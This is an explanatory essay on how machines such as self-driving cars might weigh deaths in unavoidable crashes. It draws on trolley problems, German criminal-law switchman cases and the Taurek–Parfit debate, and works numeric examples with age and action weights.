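# Age, numbers and action versus inaction when machines must weigh deaths

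## What a harm calculation has to decide

In a harm calculation, a machine scores each of its options by the harm likely to follow from it, then picks one. The standard example is a self-driving car that can no longer stop in time and will hit somebody whichever way it steers. Engineers would rather prevent such situations by having the car keep its distance and brake early, but when prevention fails the car will still do something, whether or not anyone chose that behaviour. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, face the same problem in words when a user or researcher asks them to resolve such a dilemma.

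Anyone who writes a harm calculation has to decide whether a young person's death counts for more than an old person's, whether the machine may cause one death to prevent several, and whether harm it causes by acting counts for more than harm it lets happen. Philosophers and lawyers were working on the last two questions long before self-driving cars existed, mostly through stories about trams and railway points.

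### The driver, the bystander and the switchman

The best-known of these stories takes up only a few lines of *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, a 1967 essay by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. The driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one, and the tram will kill anyone in its path. Foot compared this with the case of a judge who can stop a riot, and so save five hostages, only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases exchange one life for five, yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and most are appalled by the judge. Foot explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help.

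Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) retold Foot's story with a trolley whose brakes fail, then changed who makes the choice. In the version she named Bystander at the Switch, the driver has fainted. A passer-by sees the trolley heading for five workmen and can throw a switch to turn it onto a side track, where it would kill one. The numbers are the same as in Foot's case, but the bystander isn't driving the trolley. Thomson held that a driver who fails to turn the trolley kills the five, even if he just sits there, whereas a bystander who leaves the switch alone lets them die. She thought the bystander may still throw the switch, though she allowed that some people would feel more discomfort about this than about the driver turning the trolley.

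German criminal lawyers had considered similar cases earlier. In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler imagined a motorist who cannot stop in time but can still steer. There are people ahead of him and on both sides, and none of them can get away. Kohler asked whether the law may punish the driver for turning and killing A when B or C would have died had he driven straight on. His answer was "certainly not". Turning changes who dies without reducing the number of deaths.

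Hans Welzel's 1951 case is closer to the trolley problem. A goods wagon breaks loose on a steep mountain line and runs towards a passenger train. If it stays on its track, it will kill many people. At the last moment, a railway official switches the points to send it onto the only siding, where some workers are unloading another wagon. Three of them die, as he foresaw. In *Der Weichensteller 4.0* ("the switchman 4.0"), the criminal-law scholar Liane Wörner traces the idea to a 1930 book by Karl Engisch and remarks that every German lecture course on the general part of criminal law includes the switchman case.

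The lawyers Kohler and Welzel were concerned with whether the state may punish a person for what he did in an emergency. Wörner explains that a German court would judge Welzel's official in two steps. It would first find that he unlawfully killed three people by throwing the points, because on the prevailing view the lives in the train cannot outweigh the lives on the siding. It may then excuse him because he was caught in a tragic situation with no good way out. If he had left the points alone, he would have acted lawfully, however many passengers died. The philosophers Foot and Thomson instead took people's verdicts on the cases largely as given and looked for a principle that would explain why the verdicts differ even when the death toll is the same.

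### Doing harm and allowing it

The contrast between Thomson's driver and her bystander rests on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Doing harm means bringing it about, while allowing harm means failing to prevent harm that is already on its way. For Foot, allowing in this sense requires a sequence of events already under way and an agent who could step in but does not, such as someone who leaves a leaking tap running when they could turn it off. She separated this from a second kind of allowing, which amounts to enabling, where a person removes an obstacle that was holding events back. Someone who pulls out a plug allows the water to drain in this second sense.

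Many writers hold that it is harder to justify doing harm than allowing the same harm. The usual name for that claim is the act-omission distinction, and the name can mislead, because bodily movement does not mark the line. An actor who stays at home on the night of a performance moves no more than the owner of the leaking tap does, yet in Foot's example he spoils the play and does not merely allow it to be spoiled. Thomson's driver is a similar case. He can kill five people by keeping still, because the trolley is his to drive. (Thomson admitted that it is not easy to say exactly what makes this so.)

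The point matters in practice for machines. A car that stays in its lane and hits two pedestrians might resemble the driver, who kills whichever way he goes, or the bystander, who would only be letting people die. It is unclear from the stories which comparison fits.

### Writing the choice down beforehand

A tram driver has a second or two, sees particular men on the track, and chooses once. The people who decide how a car will behave are usually a group of engineers and managers at the manufacturer, perhaps with a regulator, and they have months. They don't see particular victims and work instead from descriptions, such as a pedestrian ahead and a cyclist to the left. The car can respond only to features that its sensors detect and its software uses, so age can affect the outcome only if the car can estimate it and someone has allowed the software to use the estimate.

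A decision built into the software applies in every car that runs it, so a choice that a driver would make once becomes a policy. Leaving the matter out also settles it, since a car with no instruction to swerve to reduce deaths will follow whatever path the rest of its software produces. The policy may not be a line of code that someone can read. Wörner notes that developers intend these systems to keep learning to recognise their surroundings, so nobody can foresee each reaction in detail. She also argues that the programmer cannot use the switchman's excuse, because the programmer does not have to choose between victims in an emergency.

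The stories also assume a certainty that is rare in traffic. Foot wrote of her own case that, outside a thought experiment, one could hardly ever be sure the lone workman would die, since he might manage to cling to the tunnel wall while the tram passed. She put this uncertainty aside to examine the principle, but a car has to deal with it. The car must estimate whether a given path ends in a collision, how hard the impact will be and whether the person struck will survive, all of which are difficult to predict.

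The natural unit for such estimates is expected deaths, calculated by adding up the probability of dying for each person at risk under an option. In Foot's case every probability is 1, so the expected deaths are five for one option and one for the other.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a car cannot stop. If it stays in its lane, it hits two people aged 80, each of whom has a 50% chance of dying. If it swerves, it hits one person aged 20, who has a 60% chance of dying. The car's occupants are safe either way. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 if the car stays in its lane and 0.6 if it swerves.

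Two further quantities turn these figures into a choice. The age weight is the factor by which a death counts for more or less because of the victim's age. The action weight is the factor by which a death that the machine causes by intervening counts for more than a death it lets happen. A value of 1 means no difference in either case. Write *p* for a person's probability of dying, *a* for that person's age weight and *w* for the action weight. The rule is then to swerve if

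*w* × (sum of *a* × *p* over everyone at risk if the car swerves) < (sum of *a* × *p* over everyone at risk if the car stays).

Under this formula, the car swerves if the action weight times the age-weighted expected deaths from swerving is less than the age-weighted expected deaths from staying in lane. The formula treats staying in lane as the default outcome, the baseline for judging whether an option harms anyone, and that choice is open to dispute.

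With every weight at 1, the rule just counts expected deaths. Swerving brings 0.6 and staying brings 1.0, so the car swerves. Over a thousand such crashes, always swerving would kill about 600 people aged 20, and always staying would kill about 1,000 people aged 80. The verdict is fairly robust to errors in the estimates. It holds until each older person's chance of dying falls below 30%, when staying brings fewer expected deaths.

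Counting years of life reverses the choice. Suppose that a person of 80 has about 9 years left and a person of 20 about 60. The expected loss is then 2 × 0.5 × 9 = 9 life-years if the car stays and 0.6 × 60 = 36 if it swerves, so the car stays. Life-years are one way to set the age weight, and a steep one, because they make the death of a 20-year-old count 6.67 times as much as that of an 80-year-old.

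A much smaller difference in age weights would be enough to keep the car in its lane. The car stays if the 20-year-old's weight is more than 1.67 times an 80-year-old's, because staying has 1.67 times the expected deaths of swerving (1.0 divided by 0.6). The same threshold applies to the action weight. If deaths count equally at every age, but a death by swerving counts for more than 1.67 deaths that the car lets happen, the car stays in its lane and the two older people bear the risk.

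| Weights | Score for staying | Score for swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights 1 (counting deaths) | 1.0 | 0.6 | Swerve |
| Action weight 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Swerve |
| Action weight 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Stay |
| Age weight 2 for the 20-year-old | 1.0 | 1.2 | Stay |
| Action weight 1.3 and age weight 1.3 for the 20-year-old | 1.0 | 1.01 | Stay |
| Life-years (9 and 60) | 9 | 36 | Stay |

In the row with two weights of 1.3, neither weight alone would keep the car in its lane, but together they do, because they multiply to 1.69. Two people might therefore have different reasons for agreeing that the car should stay, one caring about the victim's youth and the other about the car's part in the death.

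The two reasons can be separated by placing the 20-year-old in the lane and the two 80-year-olds where the car would swerve. Counting deaths now keeps the car in its lane, because staying leads to 0.6 expected deaths and swerving to 1.0. Counting life-years sends it into the older pair unless the action weight is above 4, because staying loses 36 expected life-years and swerving loses 9. The age weight applies to people wherever they stand, whereas the action weight applies to the manoeuvre and so protects whoever is out of the car's path.

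The older stories fit the same formula if all ages count equally. Thomson's bystander would leave the switch alone only if the action weight were above 5. In Kohler's case, if one person dies either way, any action weight above 1 keeps the car going straight. Foot's driver is harder to fit. If he kills people on either track, as Thomson said, he merely allows none of the deaths, so the action weight makes no difference and the comparison is five deaths against one.

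### What the numbers leave open

Crash records can improve the estimate that an 80-year-old dies in half of such collisions, and life tables give the years that people of each age have left. If the 20-year-old's chance of dying turned out to be 30% instead of 60%, the threshold for both weights would double to 3.33. But crash records can't show whether a weight should be above or below the threshold. How many years a person loses by dying is a factual question, but whether losing more years makes a death count for more is a moral one. Whether it matters that the car causes a death rather than letting it happen is also a moral question. Setting every weight to 1 still takes a moral position, which is that neither age nor the machine's part in the death matters.

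Expected deaths also don't show how likely it is that anyone will die. If the two older people live or die independently of each other, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them dies when the car stays. If the same impact kills both or neither, that chance is only 50%, which is lower than the 60% from swerving. Expected deaths from staying are 1.0 in both cases, so a designer who most wanted to avoid any death would also need to know whether the two deaths are linked. The formula also leaves out how the people came to be in danger. Thomson imagined that the five on the track might be Mafia members in workmen's clothing who had tied the one man down, hoping that somebody would turn the trolley on to him. She thought that facts like these could make it preferable for the trolley to hit the five.

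Some people reject the weighing itself. Wörner describes the prevailing position in German criminal law as being that human lives cannot be balanced against one another, whether by quality (track workers against travellers) or by quantity (50 people against 3). Each life stands for itself, a principle she ties to the guarantee of human dignity in the first article of the German constitution. German writers often call this a ban on offsetting, meaning that nobody may treat the death of some people as made good by the survival of others. The ban differs from an unusually high action weight. A weight of 20 would stop the switchman from acting when 50 lives stand against 3, since the threshold there is about 16.7, but would let him act if there were 100 passengers on the train. The ban would stop him in both cases.

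Another way of refusing is to leave the outcome to chance. The philosopher John Taurek had questioned whether numbers should count at all, and Thomson thought it possible, but far from certain, that he would have the trolley driver flip a coin. A machine could easily do that, but it would be choosing without a harm calculation, because no setting of the two weights would justify giving five deaths and one death equal chances.

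## The case for minimising expected deaths

If the age weight and the action weight are both set to 1, the car takes whichever path has the fewest expected deaths. The case for this rule is that everyone's death is equally bad, that more deaths are worse than fewer, and that how a death comes about does not change how bad it is for the person who dies. If a car swerves and kills a pedestrian, she loses exactly what she would have lost had it stayed in its lane and killed her there.

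On this view, the age weight should be 1 because deaths are equally bad whatever the victim's age. The action weight should also be 1 because the victim loses the same whether the death results from the machine's action or its inaction. Using expected deaths also requires assuming that a 10% chance of dying for each of ten people is as bad as one certain death.

Minimising expected deaths naturally appeals to utilitarians, whose ethics, as Nyholm puts it in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (2018), is about maximising overall happiness and minimising overall suffering. But a strict utilitarian would also consider how long and how happy each life would have been. People who aren't utilitarians can accept the rule too, some out of self-interest, because nobody knows which position in a future crash will be theirs. The rule also has some popular support, since people in surveys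 tend to want other people's cars to minimise harm.

### Taurek's challenge

Philosophers have argued for about fifty years over the claim that more deaths are worse than fewer, though it looks like the safest of the three. They mostly discuss rescues, in which nobody kills anyone, so the difference between doing harm and allowing it does not arise.

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, borrowed one of these cases from Foot. He imagines having a supply of a life-saving drug that six people will die without. One needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Many people find it obvious that he should save the five, unless there is something special about one of the six (the person who needs the full supply might be about to negotiate a lasting peace, for example). Taurek thought he had no such obligation.

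Taurek first thought that if the drug belonged to the one man, David, he could take it himself without wronging any of the five strangers. If someone told David that five deaths would be far worse than his own, he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" Taurek then imagined that the drug belonged to a third person who likes David. If David may put his own survival first, Taurek argued, someone else who owes the five nothing may also put David's survival first. He added that a real obligation to save five lives could hardly give way to a mere liking. Liking David would not release an army doctor from treating five of his own soldiers.

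Taurek also objected to adding up losses. When five people die, each loses one life, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. Many people's minor headaches likewise do not add up to anyone having a migraine. Taurek would add up the value of objects. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects and he could save either five or one, he would save the five, because together they are worth five times as much to him. But a person's loss matters to Taurek mainly because of what it means to that person. He therefore compares what David stands to lose with what any one of the others stands to lose, and in the drug case these losses are equal.

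With no reason to prefer either side, Taurek would toss a coin to give all six people a 50% chance. He would do the same with fifty people against one. Readers disagree about whether he thought the coin toss was required. Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, takes Taurek to hold that we should toss a coin, because only an equal chance treats everyone with equal concern and respect. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, points out that Taurek said only what he *would* do, and reads him as allowing a rescuer to save either group without tossing one.

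Taurek discussed a case he expected to be difficult for his view. A volcano threatens an island with a large crowd at the north end and a handful of people at the south, and the captain of the only Coast Guard ship tosses a coin and heads south. Taurek accepted that the captain may well have a duty to go north, but he did not think this was because five hundred deaths are worse than five. The islanders have equal claims on the ship, and if none of them knew where they would be when the volcano erupted, they could all have agreed beforehand to a policy of saving the most people. He added that people who already know they live in the thinly populated south would have no such reason to agree. A regulator who writes a rule for everyone on the road looks more like the captain than like the private owner of a drug, so Taurek's own reasoning leaves room for cars that save the greater number.

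### Parfit's reply

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) argued against inferring what anyone else may do from what David may do. In his example, somebody can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, at no cost to herself. Most people think she should save the life. Most also think the second stranger could save his arm if the choice were his. By Taurek's reasoning, anyone may therefore save the arm. Parfit replied that the permission is agent-relative, meaning that it belongs to the person who would bear the loss. It allows the stranger to save *his own* arm, but a third party would not be saving her own. Similarly, David may use his own drug to save himself, but this doesn't show that a third party may choose David over the five.

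Taurek accepted that his principle allows a third party to save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Parfit could think of nobody else who would accept this and also believe that people may put themselves first.

Parfit treated friendship in much the same way. If the owner of the drug merely prefers David, most people would conclude that he ought to save the five. But if he loves David, losing David would be terrible for him, and that may release him from a duty that people who would lose nothing still have.

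Parfit's argument for adding up suffering across people starts with a single person. She might decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse than one migraine, because she would suffer more in total. The comparison is rough, but it makes sense even though she never feels all fifty headaches at once. If fifty people have one headache each, the total is about as great, in the same sense of "total". Taurek could still say that totals across different people have no moral importance, but he would then have to accept that a million people suffering is no worse than one person suffering to the same degree.

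Taurek also doubted that one outcome can be worse than another in itself, rather than worse for somebody. He seemed to assume that, special obligations aside, the only moral reason to prevent an outcome is that it would be worse than the alternative. Parfit objected that, together, these views would leave people without special obligations no moral reason to prevent even a disaster that is worse for everyone.

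Parfit did see some case for tossing a coin, since it would give David a chance of survival that he would not otherwise have. But a coin toss would also give the stranger who might lose his arm a chance to keep it, and if he won, the other stranger would die. Parfit thought that the life at stake outweighs the case for a coin toss there, and that the five lives outweigh it in David's case. David is unlucky to be outnumbered, but a coin toss could save him only if the five died.

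Taurek concluded that a policy of saving the larger group fails to show equal concern for each person. Parfit concluded the opposite: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

### Balancing one person against another

Parfit's reply will satisfy people who accept aggregation, which means combining what happens to different people. Many critics of utilitarianism reject aggregation, but some of them still think that a rescuer must save the five. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have tried to show how a rescuer could be required to do so without aggregation. *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett, 2009) sets out their argument using a case with three people.

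Suppose that only Alan needs a medicine. A rescuer who can easily give it to him must do so. Now suppose that Bob needs it too and the rescuer can save only one of them. The reason to save Bob balances the reason to save Alan, so the rescuer may choose either. Then add Christine, who can be saved along with Bob but not with Alan. If the rescuer were still free to save either side, he would be deciding as if she weren't there, and Christine could complain that her life had counted for nothing. Her life must therefore make some difference. The reason to save her breaks the tie between Alan and Bob, so the rescuer must save her and Bob. If the choice is between David and five other people, the reason to save one of the five balances the reason to save David, and the reasons to save the other four break the tie.

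It is doubtful that this avoids aggregation. Christine's claim is no stronger than Alan's, and if she were alone against him there would be a tie, as there was with Bob. Her claim settles the matter only when Bob's is on the same side, which looks like weighing two people together against one. Otsuka, in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, rejects the claim that Kamm and Scanlon can justify saving more people without aggregating. Kamm took up his criticism in *Aggregation and two moral methods* (2005) and re-examined what balancing and tie-breaking mean. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, quotes Scanlon as saying that he had been "under no illusion" that he had solved the problem. The difficulty affects people who want to justify saving the greater number without aggregating, but not those who accept aggregation and want to minimise expected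 deaths.

Doggett objects to an earlier step in the argument. He thinks Christine makes a difference even if the rescuer may save either side, because the rescuer may now save her, and must save her if he saves Bob. A rule of saving the greater number treats a fourth person similarly. If Diane joins Bob and Christine on an island, the rule already required the rescuer to go there, and Diane only changes who gets into the boat.

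Muñoz compares rescues with votes to explain what is missing. Majority rule treats voters as equals because it makes no difference which people hold which preference. The same is true of a unanimity rule, under which one option beats another only if everyone prefers it. But one extra vote can break a tie under majority rule, while under unanimity a vote of five against one is a deadlock, and so is fifty against one. The arguments of Kamm and Scanlon require each person to have the power to break a tie, and Muñoz argues that this doesn't follow from treating people as equals. He makes the same point against Parfit's closing line.

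Kamm has a second argument, which doesn't depend on breaking ties. Saving Bob and Christine is better than saving only Bob, since it is better for Christine and no worse for anyone else. Saving only Bob is just as good as saving only Alan, so saving Bob and Christine is better than saving only Alan. The same reasoning works for heights, because anyone taller than Bob is also taller than a person of Bob's height. Muñoz answers that Taurek can deny that one survival is exchangeable for another. Alan's death is a loss to Alan and Bob's is a loss to Bob, and even if neither is worse, the two may not be equal in the strict sense the argument requires. Muñoz finds Taurek's view "bordering on incredible", but he suspects that no argument from neutral premises can settle whether numbers count.

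### A cost of refusing to add

Otsuka tries to show that refusing to aggregate leads to irrational choices. In his example, a disease has paralysed all the limbs of four people, and a rescuer has three pills. For three of the patients, one pill restores both arms and further pills do nothing. For the fourth, each pill restores one limb.

| Option | Limbs restored in the group of three | Limbs restored in the fourth person | Total |
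|---|---|---|---|
| A: one pill to each of the three | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 6 |
| B: two pills to the group, one to the fourth | 2, 2, 0 | 1 | 5 |
| C: one pill to the group, two to the fourth | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| D: all three pills to the fourth | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the rescuer never combines different people's claims, but always prefers to meet the larger of two individual claims. She prefers A to B because they differ only in who gets one pill, which restores two limbs to one person under A but only one limb to another under B. For the same reason, she prefers B to C and C to D. But when she compares D directly with A, the fourth person stands to gain three limbs under D, and nobody in the group stands to gain more than two under A. She therefore prefers D to A, and her preferences form a cycle. Adding up the limbs restored ranks the options without a cycle, with A first. Cyclic preferences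 would be a practical fault in a machine too, because whichever option it chose, it would rank another higher.

According to Otsuka, the circle is also a problem for Scanlon, because Scanlon refuses to aggregate people's claims but compares them in pairs. Taurek can avoid it because he didn't think that a rescuer must always meet the larger claim. That is why he could allow someone to save an arm and let a stranger die, a view few people will want to accept. *Don't Count on Taurek* rejects Otsuka's argument but develops a similar one, and concludes that Taurek's position leads to inconsistent choices.

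### Four rules for five against one

In the drug case, these competing views give David and the five different chances of survival. Two other rules are a lottery weighted by group size and a rule that adds claims together only when they are similar in weight.

| Rule | Chance for each of the five | Chance for the one | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 100% | 0% | 1 |
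| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Hold a lottery weighted by group size | 83.3% | 16.7% | 1.67 |
| Aggregate only claims of similar weight | 100% | 0% | 1 |

In the weighted lottery, each of the six people has one ticket. If any of the five wins, the rescuer saves all five, because saving the other four makes nobody worse off. David has a one-in-six chance of being saved. The philosopher Jens Timmermann defends a lottery of this kind, which gives everyone some chance and improves a group's odds with each extra member. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, also takes a position between Taurek's and Parfit's, holding that numbers are always relevant and may sometimes be decisive.

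A weighted lottery leads to far fewer expected deaths than a coin toss when the groups are very unequal. With fifty people against one, a coin toss gives 25.5 expected deaths and the lottery about 1.96. In general, for groups of *m* and *n* people, a coin toss gives (*m* + *n*)/2 expected deaths and the lottery gives 2*mn*/(*m* + *n*), which is never more than twice the size of the smaller group. Anyone who minimises expected deaths will still object to the lottery, since it sometimes lets the larger group die. Scanlon objects instead that if the rescuer has already given full weight to the importance of saving David, there is no unfairness that would call for a draw.

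The last rule in the table is usually called limited aggregation. It lets claims add up only when they are close enough in strength to compete with one another. All six people in the drug case face death, so the rule gives the same result as counting heads. The results can differ when the stakes are unequal. Many people think that a rescuer should save one person from dying even if this leaves any number of others with headaches. A rule that adds up every harm implies that enough headaches would outweigh the death, unless it gives headaches no moral weight.

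Parfit suspected that such judgements often have another source. He asked whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind rather than save any number of blind people from getting arthritis. Blindness is the greater harm, but the one person would end up no worse off than the others, since each would have both conditions. Anyone who hesitates to say yes may care about helping those who are worst off, and may have no general objection to adding small harms together.

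Counting only deaths avoids weighing many headaches against a life, but the same problem returns with risk. Suppose a car must either hit a cyclist, who has a 60% chance of dying, or collide with a bus and expose each of its 20 passengers to a 5% chance. The bus collision has more expected deaths (1.0 against 0.6), so a car that minimises expected deaths hits the cyclist. Someone who applied limited aggregation to risks might say that a 5% risk is too small to compete with a 60% risk and steer towards the bus, although, if the passengers' deaths are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one would die. Someone who applied it to deaths would say that a passenger who dies loses as much as the cyclist would. Limited aggregation gives a car no clear instruction until its supporters choose between these versions.

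### Matched cases of killing and letting die

So far the argument has concerned whom to rescue. But a car may have to steer into one person to spare five, so a defender of the rule must also show that steering into someone is no harder to justify than letting that person die. It is not enough to claim that how people die makes no difference to them, because someone could agree and still think it affects what the driver is permitted to do.

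James Rachels argued against the act-omission distinction using a pair of bathtub cases that differ only in whether a man does harm or allows it. An invented pair of cases on a hillside works in the same way. A man who wants his brother dead releases the handbrake of a parked car, which rolls down and kills his brother. Another man climbs a hill with the same plan but finds the handbrake already slipping. He could easily pull it, but he stands and watches the car kill his brother. The second man seems no better than the first. If doing harm were always worse than allowing it, he should seem better, since the two cases are otherwise alike.

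Shelly Kagan replies that a factor may matter in some cases even though it makes no difference in a matched pair. Good tyres, for instance, matter on a wet road even though they make no difference to a car that never leaves the garage. Both men on the hillside act out of malice, and the difference between killing and watching may add nothing to that. It could still matter when a driver with no ill will has to choose between strangers.

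The reply also means that opponents of the minimising rule cannot show that killing is always worse than letting die by finding one pair of cases in which it seems worse. The formula for the car uses a single action weight for all crashes. If Kagan is right, a designer may need a weight of 1 in some crashes and a much higher one in others, and a reason for treating them differently.

### Killing one patient to save five

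The transplant case is the hardest one for the view that machines should minimise expected deaths. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) recounts Foot's comparison of two doctors. The first divides a drug among five patients instead of giving it all to one patient who needs the full amount. The second could save five patients by killing another and distributing his organs. Foot thought that the first doctor may withhold the drug from the one patient, but that the second clearly may not kill for organs. The numbers are the same in both cases, and with both weights at 1, a harm calculation favours the operation.

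A defender can appeal to medical uncertainty to avoid this result only if each transplant has a 20% chance of success or less. If each of the five has a 30% chance of being saved by the new organ, killing the healthy patient brings 1 + (5 × 0.7) = 4.5 expected deaths, and refusing brings 5.

John Harris accepted the conclusion and proposed what he called the survival lottery. Everyone in a society with perfected transplant surgery receives a number. Whenever two or more patients could be saved with different organs but none are available, a computer draws a number at random. Doctors kill the person who holds it and use that person's organs. Harris suggested refinements, such as keeping a fair spread of ages among those chosen and denying transplants to patients who had caused their own organ failure.

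Harris's argument for the lottery also appeals to self-interest. In a hypothetical society of a million people, 500 would die of organ failure each year, and every donor could save five. Under the lottery, doctors would kill 100 people and save all 500, so each person's yearly risk of dying from organ failure or being killed for their organs would fall from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000. Harris admitted that people still find it unacceptable to sacrifice a healthy person and remain confident that killing differs from letting die. Hübner and White think the lottery counts against harm-minimising cars, because the self-interest argument for those cars has the same structure.

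Defenders can also answer that killing patients for their organs would not minimise deaths. People who feared being killed would avoid hospitals, and some would die of treatable illnesses. This may well be a good reason not to adopt the practice, but it doesn't adequately explain why a single secret operation would be wrong, since it implies that the doctor would be wrong to kill the patient only if somebody might find out.

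A defender could instead give up the claim that the action weight is always 1, but any single weight gives the same verdict on the transplant and Thomson's Bystander at the Switch. The bystander's threshold of 5 applies to the surgeon too, since each would kill one person to save five. The German ban on offsetting would also forbid both acts. Anyone who would throw the switch but refuse to operate needs a difference between the cases that the formula leaves out.

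## The case against killing some to save others

Foot distinguished the tram driver from the transplant surgeon by the kind of duty on each side of the choice. Negative duties are duties to refrain from something, such as killing or robbing, while positive duties are duties to help. Foot also counted acts of charity that nobody strictly owes as positive duties.

The driver has a negative duty not to injure the five and another not to injure the one. He kills whether he drives on or steers away, so he can't keep both duties, and the only sensible course is to cause the least injury. The surgeon has a positive duty to help his five patients, but he would break a negative duty by operating. Foot thought negative duties were stricter, and she denied that the driver's case permits the surgeon to break one to meet a positive duty. The doctor who divides the scarce drug breaks no negative duty,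 because he is only choosing whom to help.

Foot thought letting people die could be a serious wrong, and that a man who starves his child to death is as much a murderer as one who uses poison. But she thought it nonsense to pretend that people who fail to prevent starvation abroad have done the same as people who send poisoned food. She also held that parents may not commit murder to feed their starving children, even though they have the strictest possible duty to help them.

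Foot had once preferred a different explanation, the doctrine of double effect, under which a person may sometimes cause a death that he foresees but does not intend, although it would be wrong to aim at the same death. The driver has no use for the workman's death, whereas the surgeon needs the body. She gave the doctrine up partly because of another hospital case. The staff can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom they cannot move. Nobody aims at his death, since it is no use to anyone, yet making the gas still seems wrong.

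Foot's choice of explanation matters for cars. When a car swerves away from a crowd and hits a pedestrian, hitting the pedestrian does nothing to save the crowd, so the doctrine of double effect offers little objection to swerving. Foot's distinction offers a serious objection, but only if driving on would count as merely failing to help the crowd.

Foot said she was not arguing that it is always wrong to injure one person to help others, whatever the balance of good and evil. She also accepted killing someone who would die anyway. In her example, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a flooding cave, trapping a party of potholers behind him. If his head is inside and he will drown with the rest, she thought it reasonable to blast him out with dynamite.

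### The bystander's permission

Unlike the driver, the bystander in Thomson's version has a negative duty to the one man and only a positive duty to the five. The surgeon has the same duties, so Foot's account seems to forbid the bystander to throw the switch. Because Thomson thought in 1985 that he may throw it, she concluded that Foot had not explained the difference between his case and the surgeon's.

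She also showed that killing fewer people is not always an excuse, even for someone who will otherwise have killed more. Suppose the surgeon's five patients need organs because he poisoned them for their money and has since repented. If he does nothing, he will have murdered five people, and if he operates, he will have killed only one. He still may not cut up the healthy man. Thomson thought Foot could reply by limiting the driver's permission to a choice between two things he could do now, each of which would kill. Likewise, a manufacturer's responsibility for faulty brakes that have put five pedestrians in danger does not by itself give it the right to kill a sixth person to save them.

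Thomson's own explanation in 1985 of why the bystander may turn the trolley had two conditions. He makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, and the means he uses don't in themselves infringe a right of that one person. If he turns the trolley and the workman escapes, he has done the workman no wrong. Pushing a fat man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley would wrong the man even if he landed unhurt. The surgeon meets neither condition, because he doesn't transfer his patients' organ failure to the healthy man, and cutting the man up infringes his rights.

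In this account, moving a danger differs from creating one. If poisonous fumes are drifting from the building next door towards a room with five patients, Thomson thought that someone may divert them towards a room with one patient. But if a ceiling is about to fall on the five, and the machinery that would hold it up releases poisonous fumes into the room with one patient, she thought that nobody may switch it on.

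Thomson rejected two simpler explanations. The first is Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, which seems to condemn the surgeon but not the bystander. To test it, she imagined a side track that loops back towards the five, so that the trolley will reach them unless the lone workman's body stops it. The bystander now needs the workman as much as the surgeon needs his patient, but she doubted that an extra stretch of track could make much moral difference. The second explanation is that track workers accept the risks of their job. They never agreed to be run over to save their colleagues, and she thought it would be just as permissible to turn the trolley if all six were young children.

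A car that swerves from five pedestrians towards one seems to meet both of Thomson's conditions, since the car itself is the danger and steering it infringes nobody's rights. Pushing an occupied van into the path of a runaway lorry would not meet them, because that would resemble pushing the man off the footbridge. Thomson was less sure of the principle than of the verdicts, and admitted that it wasn't clear to her why redirecting a threat should be exempt. She also suspected that the bystander wrongs the workman even though it is permissible to turn the trolley. The workman did not volunteer his life for the five, she wrote, and "the bystander volunteered it for him."

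### Why Thomson withdrew it

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson decided that the bystander may not throw the switch after all. *The Trolley Non-Problem?*, a 2012 post on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, sets out her argument. She gives the bystander a third option, so he can let the five die, turn the trolley right and kill the workman, or turn it left and kill himself. Thomson held that killing the workman would plainly be wrong. If the bystander wants to do a good deed and could make the sacrifice himself, he may not force it on someone else. She compared him to a man who wants to give to Oxfam, doesn't feel like spending his own money, and steals some to send.

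Thomson did not think the bystander must kill himself either. She even thought that willingness to die on learning only that five others would live shows "a serious moral defect in a person". So he may leave the switch alone. Finally, she supposed that he cannot turn the trolley left, toward himself, after all, which puts him back in the original case. She held that losing the chance to sacrifice himself does not entitle him to sacrifice the workman.

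Thomson thus returned to Foot's account, under which the driver may steer towards the one man but the bystander may not. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, describes the trolley problem as the task of justifying the belief that it is permissible to turn the trolley but not to push a person in front of it. If turning it is also wrong, that belief is false and there is nothing to justify. Kamm (2024) similarly discusses the idea that the difference between killing and letting die may eliminate what Thomson had come to regard as the problem.

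The step from three options back to two is open to doubt. If I have my own boat ready, I may not take a stranger's boat to save drowning swimmers just to keep mine dry. But it may still be permissible to take his if I have none. Thomson could answer that the stranger loses only the use of a boat, while the workman loses his life. But then the objection to killing the workman depends on what he loses, and not only on the bystander making someone else bear the burden of his good deed. The blog post's writer comes close to this point when he asks whether the trolley may run over the man's toe, or his iPod, to save five lives. He thinks it probably should, and he is also unsure what to say if there are 500 people on the main track.

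*Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* (2023) argues that Thomson fails to show that turning the trolley is wrong, and *Thomson's Trolley Problem* also concludes that her later view is mistaken. Her change of mind still removes some of the support for programming a car to swerve, because designers can no longer cite her bystander case as one that everyone who has thought about it accepts.

Her extra option also has a counterpart on the road, where a car could spare five pedestrians either by hitting a sixth or by driving into a wall and killing its passenger. If the car is in the bystander's position, Thomson's argument implies that the passenger may refuse the wall, but may not have the sixth pedestrian killed instead, so the five die. If the car is in the driver's position, she would still let it steer towards the sixth pedestrian.

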